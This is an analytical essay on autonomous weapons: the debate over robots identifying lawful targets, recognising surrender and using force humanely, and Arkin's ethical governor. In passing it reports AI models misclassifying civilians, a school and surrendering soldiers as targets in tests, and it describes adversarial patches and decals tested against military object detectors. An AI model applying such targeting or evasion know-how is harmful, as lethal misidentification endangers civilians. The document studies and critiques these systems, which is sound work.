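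Arkin replies that a robot need only be better than the soldiers it works beside, not perfect. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* collects evidence of how soldiers fall short. In a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq, 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and about 10% reported mistreating noncombatants or damaging property unnecessarily. Arkin also cites "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. This may have contributed to the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

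The survey is troubling, but it mostly concerns mistreatment of civilians rather than failure to recognise them. A marine who kicks a man he knows to be a civilian has identified him correctly. A robot without anger might not kick him, but that is no reason to think it would be better at telling who is a civilian. The *Vincennes* and the Kabul strike are more relevant, because people misread what they were looking at. These cases show that human judgement can fail, but not how often it fails or whether a machine would have done better with the same information.

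Sharkey and Arkin disagree less about the technology of their time than their conclusions suggest. Sharkey complained that Arkin's software relied on recognition systems that others had yet to develop. Arkin listed telling combatants from noncombatants among the unsolved problems and expected success "not soon and not easily". Sharkey thought that even limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances might take up to fifty years, which was far too pessimistic.

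Arkin (2015) would also start with narrow circumstances, recommending such weapons only for specialised missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding a demilitarised zone, and for intense wars between states rather than counterinsurgency, so that they rarely meet civilians. This amounts to choosing places with a favourable base rate. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow agrees that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged. He also argues that such targeting may fail to respect the humanity of the enemy, and better recognition would not answer that objection. The depot road would fall outside Arkin's limits if farmers used it every day. An army could close the road to civilians, and this might improve accuracy more than a better camera would.

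### Canning's rule: machines against machines

John Canning's proposal avoids much of this by keeping people off the robot's list of targets. In the slides for *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, Canning argues that tying a human operator to every armed robot to prevent accidental killings ruins the performance and economics of a large robot force. Canning would instead "let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". By itself, the robot may attack only weapons and other military objects. To attack a person, an operator takes over by remote control. A "dial-a-level" setting switches between the two modes.

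Canning proposes that the robot target an enemy's weapon or its projectile, not the person using it. The robot would first warn the enemy, perhaps through a powerful loudspeaker, that it was about to destroy his weapon, and might use a non-lethal device to drive him away from it. He would survive if he abandoned the weapon but die if he kept using it.

The Register pointed out in 2007 that a robot allowed to destroy weapons without human approval could decide to destroy an AK-47, and the death of the person holding it would count as collateral damage. With a machine gun, destroying a rifle in a man's hands is nearly the same act as shooting him. A defender could invoke double effect and argue that the robot aims only at the rifle and the death is a side effect, but that reasoning would let the robot shoot almost any armed person, as long as its software labelled the rifle as the target.

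Canning's slides also quote a US Air Force lawyer who says that where both are lawful targets, there is legally no difference between targeting a person with a gun and targeting the gun. This weakens the rule, because a robot that aims at a rifle still has to find out who is carrying it. If the rifleman is an enemy soldier, the army may attack him anyway. If he is a herdsman worried about thieves, his rifle doesn't contribute to the enemy's war effort, so it is not a military objective either.

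The warning is the more useful part of the proposal because the person's response gives the robot new evidence. A farmer told to drop his hoe will probably drop it. But he may not hear the warning or understand the language, and if he does comply, the robot must recognise that he has, which raises the same difficulties as recognising surrender.

Canning's precedents also stretch the word "machine" to include crewed vessels. Missile defences such as the Phalanx gun and the Patriot system mostly shoot at uncrewed targets, but the slides also list an anti-ship missile and the CAPTOR mine, which launched a torpedo at submarines and ignored surface ships. A submarine's crew cannot put it down and walk away. Canning acknowledges the related danger of mistaking a cruise ship for a warship. The rule would not have protected the passengers on the Iranian airliner, since an aircraft is a machine.

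The rule works best for uncrewed targets such as incoming missiles, drones and unattended radars. It would also have protected the girl with the goats, who had a radio and no weapon. A narrower version would let the robot attack an object only with good evidence that nobody was in, on or holding it. That would rule out the AK-47 and most tanks as targets. It would come close to the proposed international ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but would restrict attacks on crewed vehicles more tightly.

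### What recognition tests have measured

*YOLOatr* (2025) describes a system that recognises targets in thermal images with up to 99.6% accuracy, at distances of up to five kilometres. But it describes a difficult problem in "decorrelated" testing, where the test images are less like the training images.

Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested how well detection software works when conditions change a great deal. They ran eight families of detectors, trained mainly on civilian photographs, on 3,316 frames from 80 military videos. The videos were filmed from the air in France and from the ground in Norway, some of them in snow or rain. The footage was private, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it. The researchers measured average precision, a score out of 100 that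 falls when a detector misses objects or marks things that aren't there. The best detector scored about 29, even though a detection needed to overlap the true outline only by half. On a stricter version of the score, every detector stayed below 10 for small objects seen from the air. Large, close figures of people were much easier to detect, and every detector in its original form scored at least 58 on them.

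An army could achieve better results than these, since the researchers deliberately used civilian training data and concluded that military data remained essential. Some detectors also lost points for drawing a box around a tank that left out its gun barrel, which hardly matters in combat. But the test put civilian cars and battle tanks into a single "vehicle" class, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a detector could tell a lawful target from a civilian car.

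Camouflage can make it harder to tell one type of military vehicle from another. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) compares 190 ordinary images of seven types of military vehicle with 93 images of vehicles under foliage and 141 under netting. Most were close-ups in which the vehicle was still easy to see, but its type was hard to identify because six of the seven had similar barrels, turrets, hulls and tracks.

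Attempts to deceive image-recognition software have had mixed results. In *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), attackers with full knowledge of the detector placed printable patches on images of uncrewed boats. The patches hid 6 of 33 boats from a small detector and 8 of 35 from a large one. Severe glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points, while rough sea made little difference. In 420 attempts, no patch made the software label a hostile boat as harmless. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) describes a physical test of printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles, photographed from above. The decals failed in all 21 trials within the intended range of heights. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 13%, so the result is consistent with the 12% that simulations had predicted.

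Both experiments tested whether an enemy could hide. For the farmers, the dangerous error is the opposite one, in which something harmless looks hostile. Canning worried that an enemy would trick a robot into killing the wrong people, and wanted robots to record their sensor data as evidence. Some test sets cannot be used to measure false alarms. *DroneShield-AI* reports that every picture in one of its collections of camera images contained a drone. The same detector that was so good at noticing drones identified their type correctly only 65% of the time.

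*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) describes a simulation in which three AI models that can interpret images defended an area against drones. On average, 70% of the approaching objects were hostile drones, and the rest were harmless, split evenly between birds and civilian drones. Across 240 games the models attacked at most one bird, but each attacked civilian drones dozens of times, in some cases more than a hundred. Stronger models may do better. In examples from *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), a near-frontier model recognised civilian camera drones and left them alone, while a cheaper model sent defenders to intercept them. However, a few examples can't establish an error rate, and the harmless objects in both simulations were drones and birds, not people.

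General-purpose models have also made mistakes about people. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers as targets in drone images, most of which were generated. The tests did not measure targeting accuracy. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked a primary school as a military target in 69% to 72% of trials with satellite images of Minab, Iran. The school is next to a military complex, and a model can identify a building from above but still be wrong about who uses it.

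### What happened in combat

An American strike hit the school in Minab on February 28, 2026. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) notes that US officials confirmed AI had helped analysts identify potential targets in the campaign against Iran, but Just Security cautions that the extent of AI's role in this strike is unclear. The case is evidence of how badly target identification can fail, but it can't yet be used to judge any particular software.

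There is also little sign that software has made identification safer. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined the early American use of AI for targeting in Somalia. Civilian harm increased, and the investigation found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The AI didn't necessarily cause the increase, because armies tend to adopt new tools while the fighting itself is changing. These were also tools to help people choose targets, not autonomous weapons.

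Frontliner reports that computer vision raised the success rate of Ukrainian strikes from 30% to 80%. A soldier picks the target before the software takes over, so the figure measures how often strikes hit their targets, not how well the software identifies lawful ones. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also found that human oversight remained critical in decisions to attack.

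Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a strike in which Ukrainian drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. This appears to be the strike near Bakhmut that Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites. Even if the report is accurate, it reveals little about whether drones can tell lawful targets from other people, because they do not have to do so in an area where everyone is supposed to be an enemy.

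On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays a *New York Times* investigation and bases its account on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer with still-readable object-recognition code. Nvidia does not sell the device in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). The physical evidence makes this case stronger than most claims about autonomous attacks, though an error rate can't be estimated from one strike. The setting was also unfavourable,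 because civilians in a city far outnumber soldiers. If one person in 1,000 were a soldier, a weapon searching for soldiers with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% would flag about as many civilians as soldiers.

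## Using force humanely

Suppose the robot on the depot road has correctly identified the rifleman as an enemy soldier, and the farmers have gone home. Under Payne's rule, the robot should kill him "as humanely as possible", which could mean three things.

Using force humanely could mean avoiding unnecessary suffering, which depends mostly on the weapon. An army that loaded a robot's machine gun with bullets made to expand inside the body would break this rule even if the robot shot only enemy soldiers. It could also mean using no more force than the situation needs, such as firing one round instead of a burst, or waiting for a patrol to capture an enemy soldier. Lawyers disagree about whether the law requires this restraint towards enemy fighters. Or it could mean sparing people who have given up or can no longer fight, a duty that almost nobody disputes. That duty also limits how commanders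 plan. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by a British non-profit, points out that the law bans operations conducted on the basis that there will be no survivors, which lawyers call denying quarter.

A shot that instantly kills a sleeping soldier causes no suffering, but it may be more force than necessary. Shooting someone who is surrendering is a war crime, even with lawful ammunition.

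### Whether soldiers may kill someone they could capture

According to *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 2009, force against lawful targets must not exceed what is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. Soldiers need not take extra risks, for themselves or for civilians, to capture an armed enemy alive. But where there is plainly no need for lethal force, killing him without giving him a chance to surrender "would defy basic notions of humanity". The guidance cites a maxim of Jean Pictet, a former ICRC vice president, that soldiers should capture rather than wound and wound rather than kill if the military result is the same. The experts the ICRC consulted generally thought this unworkable in large battles.

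Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war scholar, took part in the consultations but withdrew his name after reading the final draft, as he recalled in a critique also called *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. Another critic, the American colonel Hays Parks, subtitled his article "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect".

In *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (2013), Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, tried to give the ICRC's conclusion a firmer basis in treaty law. He argues that the ban on superfluous injury in Article 35 of Additional Protocol I covers manifestly unnecessary killing, and that Article 41 protects fighters who are completely defenceless and at the enemy's mercy. He illustrates the dispute with invented cases. In one, a special forces unit finds an enemy commander in the shower with his back turned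 and shoots him in the head, although it could easily seize him. In another, a platoon that is in no hurry finds a fighter at the bottom of a well, with a handgun but no food or rope, and drops three grenades on him. In a third, ten soldiers shoot an unarmed man who would resist capture, because walking back to camp with a prisoner would take longer. The third case is harder for Goodman because the soldiers save time by killing the man, and he leaves open how much inconvenience an army must accept to spare an enemy.

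Goodman concedes that, apart from the ban on superfluous injury, no treaty expressly limits force against combatants in this way. Article 57 requires attackers to choose the target that endangers civilians least, but has no equivalent for enemy soldiers. Armies often hold back, though his critics attribute this to policy rather than law. Opinio Juris' *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (2013) also argues that he misreads an authority on unnecessary death. The passage concerns weapons that make a wounded man's death inevitable after the battle, not the choice to kill a man instead of capturing him. This objection weakens one piece of Goodman's evidence for his reading of Article 35 but doesn't affect his argument from Article 41.

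Schmitt (2013), in *Wound, capture, or kill*, replies that the law contains no duty to wound or capture. But he would treat a fighter whom the enemy has "effectively captured" as already hors de combat, and he acknowledges that this would often lead to Goodman's result. Killing the man in the shower might well be unlawful under either theory.

*Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule* (Corn, Blank and colleagues, 2013) argues that soldiers may attack an enemy because he belongs to the enemy's forces, whether or not he is dangerous at that moment. They may do so until he is out of the fight (hors de combat), which the paper interprets narrowly, and he must make any surrender clear. Three of the four authors served more than 20 years in the US Army. American soldiers train to fire three-round bursts at the centre of a human silhouette, because an enemy who is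 only partly disabled can still shoot back. On this view, a duty to look for less harmful means would make soldiers hesitate, get some of them killed, and make the rule less clear when they have to apply it under fire.

The two sides disagree less in practice than their tone suggests. Goodman cites the record of an ICRC expert meeting at which nobody claimed that a commander should kill unarmed enemies who clearly could be captured without undue risk. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the law forbids such killing or armies merely choose to avoid it.

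### What changes when no soldier is at risk

The duty Goodman describes is narrow because capturing people is dangerous. In Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, he wrote that the rule applies, for example, when capture is equally effective and poses no risk to the attacker's forces. Infantry in battle can rarely meet those conditions. The robot on the road could meet them far more often, since it can wait another ten seconds without risking a soldier's life. If the duty exists, replacing soldiers with robots would make it apply to ordinary guard work as well as unusual raids.

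But the robot cannot handcuff anyone. Soldiers have to come and collect the prisoner, who may have a grenade, so they still face some risk, as do the people at the depot. The robot is also valuable to the army, which could argue that a capture is not "equally effective" if it loses a robot. That argument would probably have failed under the approach Israel's High Court took in its 2006 judgment on targeted killing. The court said that arrest should always be considered, though it was not required where the risk to soldiers' lives was too great. Since the court expected soldiers to accept some danger to arrest an enemy, it would be unlikely to excuse killing him to save a machine.

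Corn and colleagues' worry about hesitation therefore applies much less to robots. Their worry about clarity remains, because "fire unless capture would work equally well" is a very difficult instruction to program. An army could still write simpler orders, such as to give a warning first, or to hold fire for five minutes if a patrol is nearby and the man isn't advancing.

The people who equip the robot make part of this decision months earlier. Goodman suggests that a duty of restraint might bind planners more strictly than soldiers in the heat of battle. His example is a planner who sends soldiers with nothing but machine guns to clear unarmed civilians from a bridge. An army that gives its road guard a machine gun and no loudspeaker has likewise ruled out most of the humane options. Arkin's design includes a routine for choosing weapons, but that routine is meant to keep civilian harm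 low.

Adding a "non-lethal" weapon to a robot wouldn't ensure that it uses force humanely. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, prefers the term "sub-lethal" because a rubber bullet can kill someone if it hits the temple, and gas can suffocate an asthmatic. He adds that people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked with these weapons either.

None of this would persuade Schmitt that the law already contains a duty to capture. But armies could still include such a duty in their rules of engagement. The best reason not to include it was the danger to their own soldiers.

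### Arkin's case that robots could behave better than soldiers

Arkin believes that robots could eventually treat people more humanely than soldiers do. He cites better sensors and a willingness to hold fire, and argues that engineers can build robots without the fear, anger and frustration that push soldiers towards crimes. A robot working alongside soldiers could also watch everyone's behaviour and report violations, and its presence might deter some of them.

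The 2006 survey that Arkin uses to show how soldiers fall short came from the US Army Surgeon General's office. Its team collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines serving in Iraq. Besides the findings on mistreatment and on treating all noncombatants as insurgents, Arkin reports these results:

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
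| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a unit member for unnecessarily damaging or destroying private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite training | 28% | 31% |

More than a third of each group would allow torture to save a comrade or obtain important information about insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels. Troops who had lost a team member also committed more violations.

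The finding about anger supports Arkin's case most, because it links an emotion that robots lack to actual conduct. But it is only a correlation, and heavy combat could cause both the anger and the mistreatment. Most of the other figures measure attitudes, and troops may have understated what they had done even in an anonymous survey. Their reluctance to report comrades supports Arkin's idea of a robot witness, but an unarmed robot with a camera and a radio could do that job.

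The survey also gives a misconduct rate only for troops in Iraq, and nobody has a comparable rate for autonomous robots doing the same work. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends a conclusion close to Arkin's, describing modern autonomous weapons as a further step towards less brutal warfare despite their "very real limitations". Whether they make warfare less brutal depends on where armies use them and what they replace.

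Emotions can also stop people from killing. Arkin cites a US Army study from the Second World War in which only 15% of 400 men interviewed had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had had the opportunity, and a study of the Korean War in which half of the F-86 fighter pilots never fired their guns. Historians have seriously questioned the 15% figure, but if even part of the pattern is real, some people survived because a soldier did not want to shoot them. A robot would have no such reluctance, so it could obey the law more reliably than a soldier and still kill someone the soldier would have let go.

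Removing anger from the robot does not change the people who command it. Arkin's explanations for war crimes include revenge and inexperience, but also unclear orders, weak leadership and pressure to produce a high body count. A commander under that pressure can give a robot a very broad description of the enemy before activating it.

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow objects to judging robots against how soldiers actually behave. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that others kill three. We expect soldiers to follow the rules fully because they are able to, even though they often don't. Sparrow concludes that sending out a robot that will predictably break the rules is defensible only if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters. He is also unpersuaded by evidence that civilians in Pakistan's tribal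 areas preferred drone strikes to army operations, because people who must choose between two threats to their lives have not freely consented to either.

His example is convincing about deliberate killing, but less so about honest mistakes. Soldiers who take every reasonable precaution still make some mistakes, and few people would call them criminals. If a robot made fewer such mistakes on the same road, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths, and the people killed would also have grounds for complaint. This is hypothetical for now, because Arkin's side has not produced such a robot.

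### Why surrender is hard to recognise

To recognise a surrender, a robot has to know what a person is doing as well as who he is. Sparrow suggests a robot might identify a soldier by finding a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. That method would not show whether the soldier had just left cover and was laying the firearm down. Software has become much better at following human movement since Sparrow wrote in 2015, but general-purpose models still often marked surrendering soldiers as targets in the Vals AI tests.

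Better tracking would not solve the whole problem, because signals of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, and the same gesture can mean different things. Sparrow therefore thinks that a robot must ultimately recognise intentions. A person who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control. He also intends the enemy to see this, and to make it so plain that the enemy could not reasonably miss it. If he is sincere, the signal itself changes his status, and the enemy is no longer permitted to attack him.

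The rifleman may also be faking. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is a form of *perfidy*, a war crime that abuses the protection of the law. If a robot accepted every raised hand, he could raise his hands whenever it approached and pick up his rifle when it left. Sparrow points out that if no soldiers are near enough to take the man prisoner, he may be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Armies might then suspect every surrender to a robot, which would endanger people who really had given up. The best response is probably to accept doubtful surrenders and transmit video of them, because the army would usually lose only a machine to a trick, and people could later prosecute whoever was responsible.

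Wounded fighters may give no signal that they can no longer fight. *Robots and respect* describes a gravely wounded soldier, separated from his comrades, who is no longer a lawful target but may look to a robot just like a man lying in ambush. The law gives engineers little help, since the US Law of War Manual protects people "wholly disabled from fighting" but, as the Lieber Institute's *Hors De Combat* notes, never defines the phrase. Someone labelling training images would have to decide whether it covers a man with a shattered leg and a pistol within reach.

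Article 41 protects anyone who is recognised as hors de combat or who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. If the test for "should" is what an attentive soldier would notice, an army could not excuse a killing by blaming the robot's poor camera. The test can't be what the robot's own sensors could detect, because armies would then have fewer duties when they used worse robots.

Sparrow considers several ways around the problem:

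- **Human permission.** Requiring an operator's approval before every attack would work, but the robot would lose its speed and its ability to fight without a radio link.
- **Surrender beacons.** Tanks and ships could carry a device that broadcasts an agreed signal. Insurgents probably would not have one, and if armies recognised no other signal, a soldier who had lost his beacon could not surrender to a robot.
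- **Firing only at people who are shooting.** Enemies would learn to stop when a robot came near, and they would be entitled to. Sparrow counts this as a serious military cost, though for a robot guarding a depot it would be a partial success.
- **Choosing the setting.** A surrendering tank crew typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out, which a machine might recognise. Aircraft have no widely agreed way to surrender. Infantry in towns or jungle are the hardest case.

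Sparrow thinks the most promising option is to choose where the weapons are used. He also distinguishes weapons by how long they operate after launch. A torpedo may run for up to 40 minutes, and if the target ship surrenders during that time, its destruction is a tragedy but not a crime. The person who fired had checked the target, so the torpedo is on what Sparrow calls a "tight leash". The road robot is on a "long leash", because it may meet people nobody had seen when the operator switched it on a month earlier. If it can't recognise surrender, no one has checked whether those people have given up. Sparrow asks whether using it then amounts to denying quarter. It does if armies must safeguard the opportunity to surrender, but perhaps not if they must only avoid deliberately refusing it. The stricter reading makes better sense of the ban, because an army's wish that its software had been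 better doesn't help the person it killed.

### Surrenders to machines in Ukraine

Russian soldiers have surrendered to machines, but in the best-documented cases people were controlling the machines. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier used gestures to appeal to a drone above his trench. The drone's pilots, from Ukraine's 92nd Mechanized Brigade, accepted his surrender and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone. The brigade published video of the surrender, and the *Wall Street Journal* later interviewed the soldier. In July 2025, Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade reported that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its remotely operated drones and ground robots. Drones then guided them to Ukrainian lines, where infantry took them prisoner.

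A much larger surrender followed in autumn 2026. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, report the Ukrainian military's claim to have captured more than 250 Russians in the Donbas. Andriy Biletskyi, commander of the Third Army Corps, said that in one assault his forces dropped robots with heavy guns more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines. Operators controlled them from distant command centres. CNN could not verify the claims or the corps' video, although prominent Russian military bloggers complained about the surrenders. Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) also attributes the figure to the Ukrainian army and describes the robots as remotely controlled.

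The robots were probably only part of the reason the 250 men surrendered. Prisoners in the video said they had run out of supplies and had been eating bark and grass. The video also shows Ukrainian soldiers guarding them.

The Bakhmut case shows most clearly what a human operator adds, because the pilots understood an improvised plea, decided to trust it and found a way to reply. An autonomous weapon would have to do all of this by itself, and none of these reports describes one that did. The need to handle surrenders remotely is growing because some attacks now include no soldiers. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes one such assault, which Russian drones defeated. Anyone who surrendered to such a force would need an operator to direct them to soldiers elsewhere.

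### Whether being killed by a machine violates human dignity

Some critics would object even to a robot that recognised every surrender. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's expert on unlawful killings, and the philosopher Peter Asaro made versions of an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing a person with the respect that human dignity requires means that someone must consider whether that person should die.
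2. A machine can match a person to a target profile, but it cannot understand what taking a life means.
3. The operator does not consider the person either, because the operator does not know whom the machine will attack.
4. An autonomous weapon therefore violates its victims' dignity, even when the law would have allowed a soldier to kill them.

The argument's weak point is the combination of its first and third premises. Artillery crews rarely know whom they will hit, so if respect requires someone to think about each individual, most shelling violates human dignity too. If it is enough to think about a group, such as the enemy soldiers in a trench, then an operator who activates a robot against that group can also meet the requirement.

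Sparrow takes this objection seriously in *Robots and respect*. He starts from Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, whatever we intentionally do to another person must be aimed at him as a person. A robot that chose its own victims would seem to break that relationship. But one can also see the robot as a tool of the officer who launches it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates doesn't know the victims' names, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. Sparrow therefore concedes that the officer might have the necessary relationship with the people the robot kills.

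Sparrow then appeals to convention. He argues that we owe respect even to enemies, and that what counts as respect depends partly on what people widely believe. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, and societies can differ over what counts as mutilation. Surveys have found strong public hostility to letting robots kill, and he takes this as evidence that most people see such killing as deeply disrespectful. He concludes that using these weapons expresses disrespect for the enemy's humanity and that this justifies a treaty against the weapons. He admits that an argument from convention is weaker than their critics might like.

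In response to the wider dignity argument, the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher wrote that it makes little difference to the victims whether the weapon that kills them has a pilot. He also warned against stretching "dignity" to cover everything people find repugnant about war. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey noted that the word has several meanings and that other weapons also seem to violate dignity. She thought campaigners would do better to focus on compliance with the law and human control.

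Sparrow has a partial answer to Birnbacher. A missile does the same damage whether it comes from an autonomous aircraft or a piloted helicopter, but the officer who sends out the autonomous aircraft does not fire the missile. That officer kills by means of the whole autonomous system, and a means can be disrespectful even if the wounds are identical. This answers the point about wounds, but Sparrow's argument still depends on public attitudes, which could change as people get used to the weapons. The evidence for those attitudes is a few opinion surveys, while the ban on mistreating corpses has a much longer history.

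The rifleman might rather face a robot that gave him a minute to put down his weapon than a frightened soldier who shot on sight. Heyns and Asaro could reply that he deserves both the minute and a human to judge how he responds.

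## Writing the rules as a program: Arkin's ethical governor

For the robot on the depot road to give the rifleman a minute to put down his weapon, somebody has to program it to wait. Arkin's group worked on this kind of programming from 2006 to 2009 with a $300,000 grant from the US Army's research office. That was far less than any of Arkin's earlier defence grants, according to *Ethical Robots* in Communications of the ACM. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin reported to the Army that the group had finished the design and demonstrated prototypes in simulation.

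The central prototype was the ethical governor, named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within a safe speed. It is a separate program between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. The action software can propose any attack, but the governor allows only those that satisfy the coded rules. When it blocks an attack, it reports to the operator which rule the attack failed to satisfy.

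Park's *Ronald C. Arkin* summarises three other parts of Arkin's wider design. The first restricts the action software itself, so that it proposes only lawful attacks. The second, which Arkin's group based on a psychological model of guilt, tightens the rules after something has gone wrong. The third, the "responsibility advisor", deals with who answers for a mission and who may override the robot. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe it in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009).

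### What the governor checks

For each possible target, the robot's perception software supplies a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty score. Before the mission, people set the threshold that the score must meet for each class. The software might label the rifleman "combatant, 0.80". If the threshold is 0.95, the robot is not allowed to fire at him, but it can move to get a better view.

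The governor also needs facts about the surroundings. One module combines sensor readings, maps and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It recomputes these statements each time the action software proposes an attack.

Each rule is either a prohibition or an obligation, stored as a record with a plain-language description, an on/off switch and a logical formula. For instance, the prohibition that protects cultural property applies whenever the robot has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Rules from the law of war are kept in a long-term store that nobody can change without two-key permission. The rules of engagement for a mission are kept in a short-term store.

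Someone must first have authorised the robot to use lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. The governor then goes through four steps:

1. It compares the certainty with the threshold and blocks the attack if the certainty is too low.
2. It checks every active prohibition. A single one that applies is enough to block the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies him as a noncombatant and tells friendly forces to take him prisoner.
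3. It checks the active obligations. Unless at least one applies, it blocks the attack.
4. It searches for a weapon and an aim point that would cause an acceptable amount of harm, and blocks the attack if there are none.

If λ is the certainty, τ the threshold, *F*₁ to *Fₘ* the prohibitions, *O*₁ to *Oₙ* the obligations and *S* the success of the search, the robot fires only when

λ ≥ τ and not (*F*₁ or … or *Fₘ*) and (*O*₁ or … or *Oₙ*) and *S*.

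### Why permission to fire is not enough

The third step is unusual because rules of engagement often tell soldiers when they may fire and leave the choice to them. Arkin's robot can attack only if no rule prohibits it and it also has what Communications of the ACM calls a "human-generated obligation" to do so.

The law of war permits attacks on most enemy soldiers at most times, so a robot that needed only permission would have to decide which of them to shoot. Arkin's requirement leaves that decision with the people who write the rules of engagement. It also makes gaps in the rules less dangerous. If the programmers forget a prohibition, Arkin's robot will still hold its fire unless somebody has ordered attacks of that kind, whereas a robot that needs only permission will fire.

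This standard is stricter than the one soldiers face. Arkin reports that 66% of respondents to the project's opinion survey wanted robots held to higher ethical standards than soldiers. The typical respondent was a Western man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the figure is weak evidence of public opinion.

The requirement protects people less when the obligations are written broadly. One obligation in the group's demonstration was "Enemy convoys must be engaged", which covers every enemy convoy in the area. An order to engage "armed enemies on this road" would cover the rifleman whether he was attacking the depot or walking home. An obligation also rules out the mercy that the American snipers showed the girl with the goats, unless someone has added a prohibition that covers such a case.

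### The search for a proportionate attack

For the fourth step, the group gave a simulated drone a set of weapons and invented figures for each. These are the ones for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to noncombatants | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
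| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The search starts with the most effective weapon, here the bomb. It tries every release point from which the bomb would neutralise the target and throws out those that break a prohibition. For each remaining point it estimates the "carnage", meaning damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly forces, and it keeps the point with the least. (The legal test of proportionality leaves enemy fighters out of this sum.) It then looks up whether that much harm is acceptable for a target of this importance, in a table that the group also made up:

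| Military necessity of the target | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

If the harm is acceptable, the search ends and the drone attacks. If not, the search moves to the next most effective weapon. If no weapon keeps the harm acceptable, the governor blocks the attack.

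### The funeral and the convoy

The group published two demonstrations, both with a simulated fixed-wing drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. The drone was to patrol a set route and attack enemy soldiers and vehicles, but only inside two kill zones. To test the governor, the group set the action software to propose an attack on every enemy it identified.

In the first case, the drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral, in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The case is based on a real event from 2006, when American forces in Afghanistan watched a large group of Taliban at a funeral through a drone's camera and did not attack. In the simulation, the drone identifies the fighters confidently and the action software proposes to bomb them. The map marks the cemetery as a cultural landmark, and targets near such landmarks are prohibited, so the governor blocks the attack at the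 second step, without weighing casualties.

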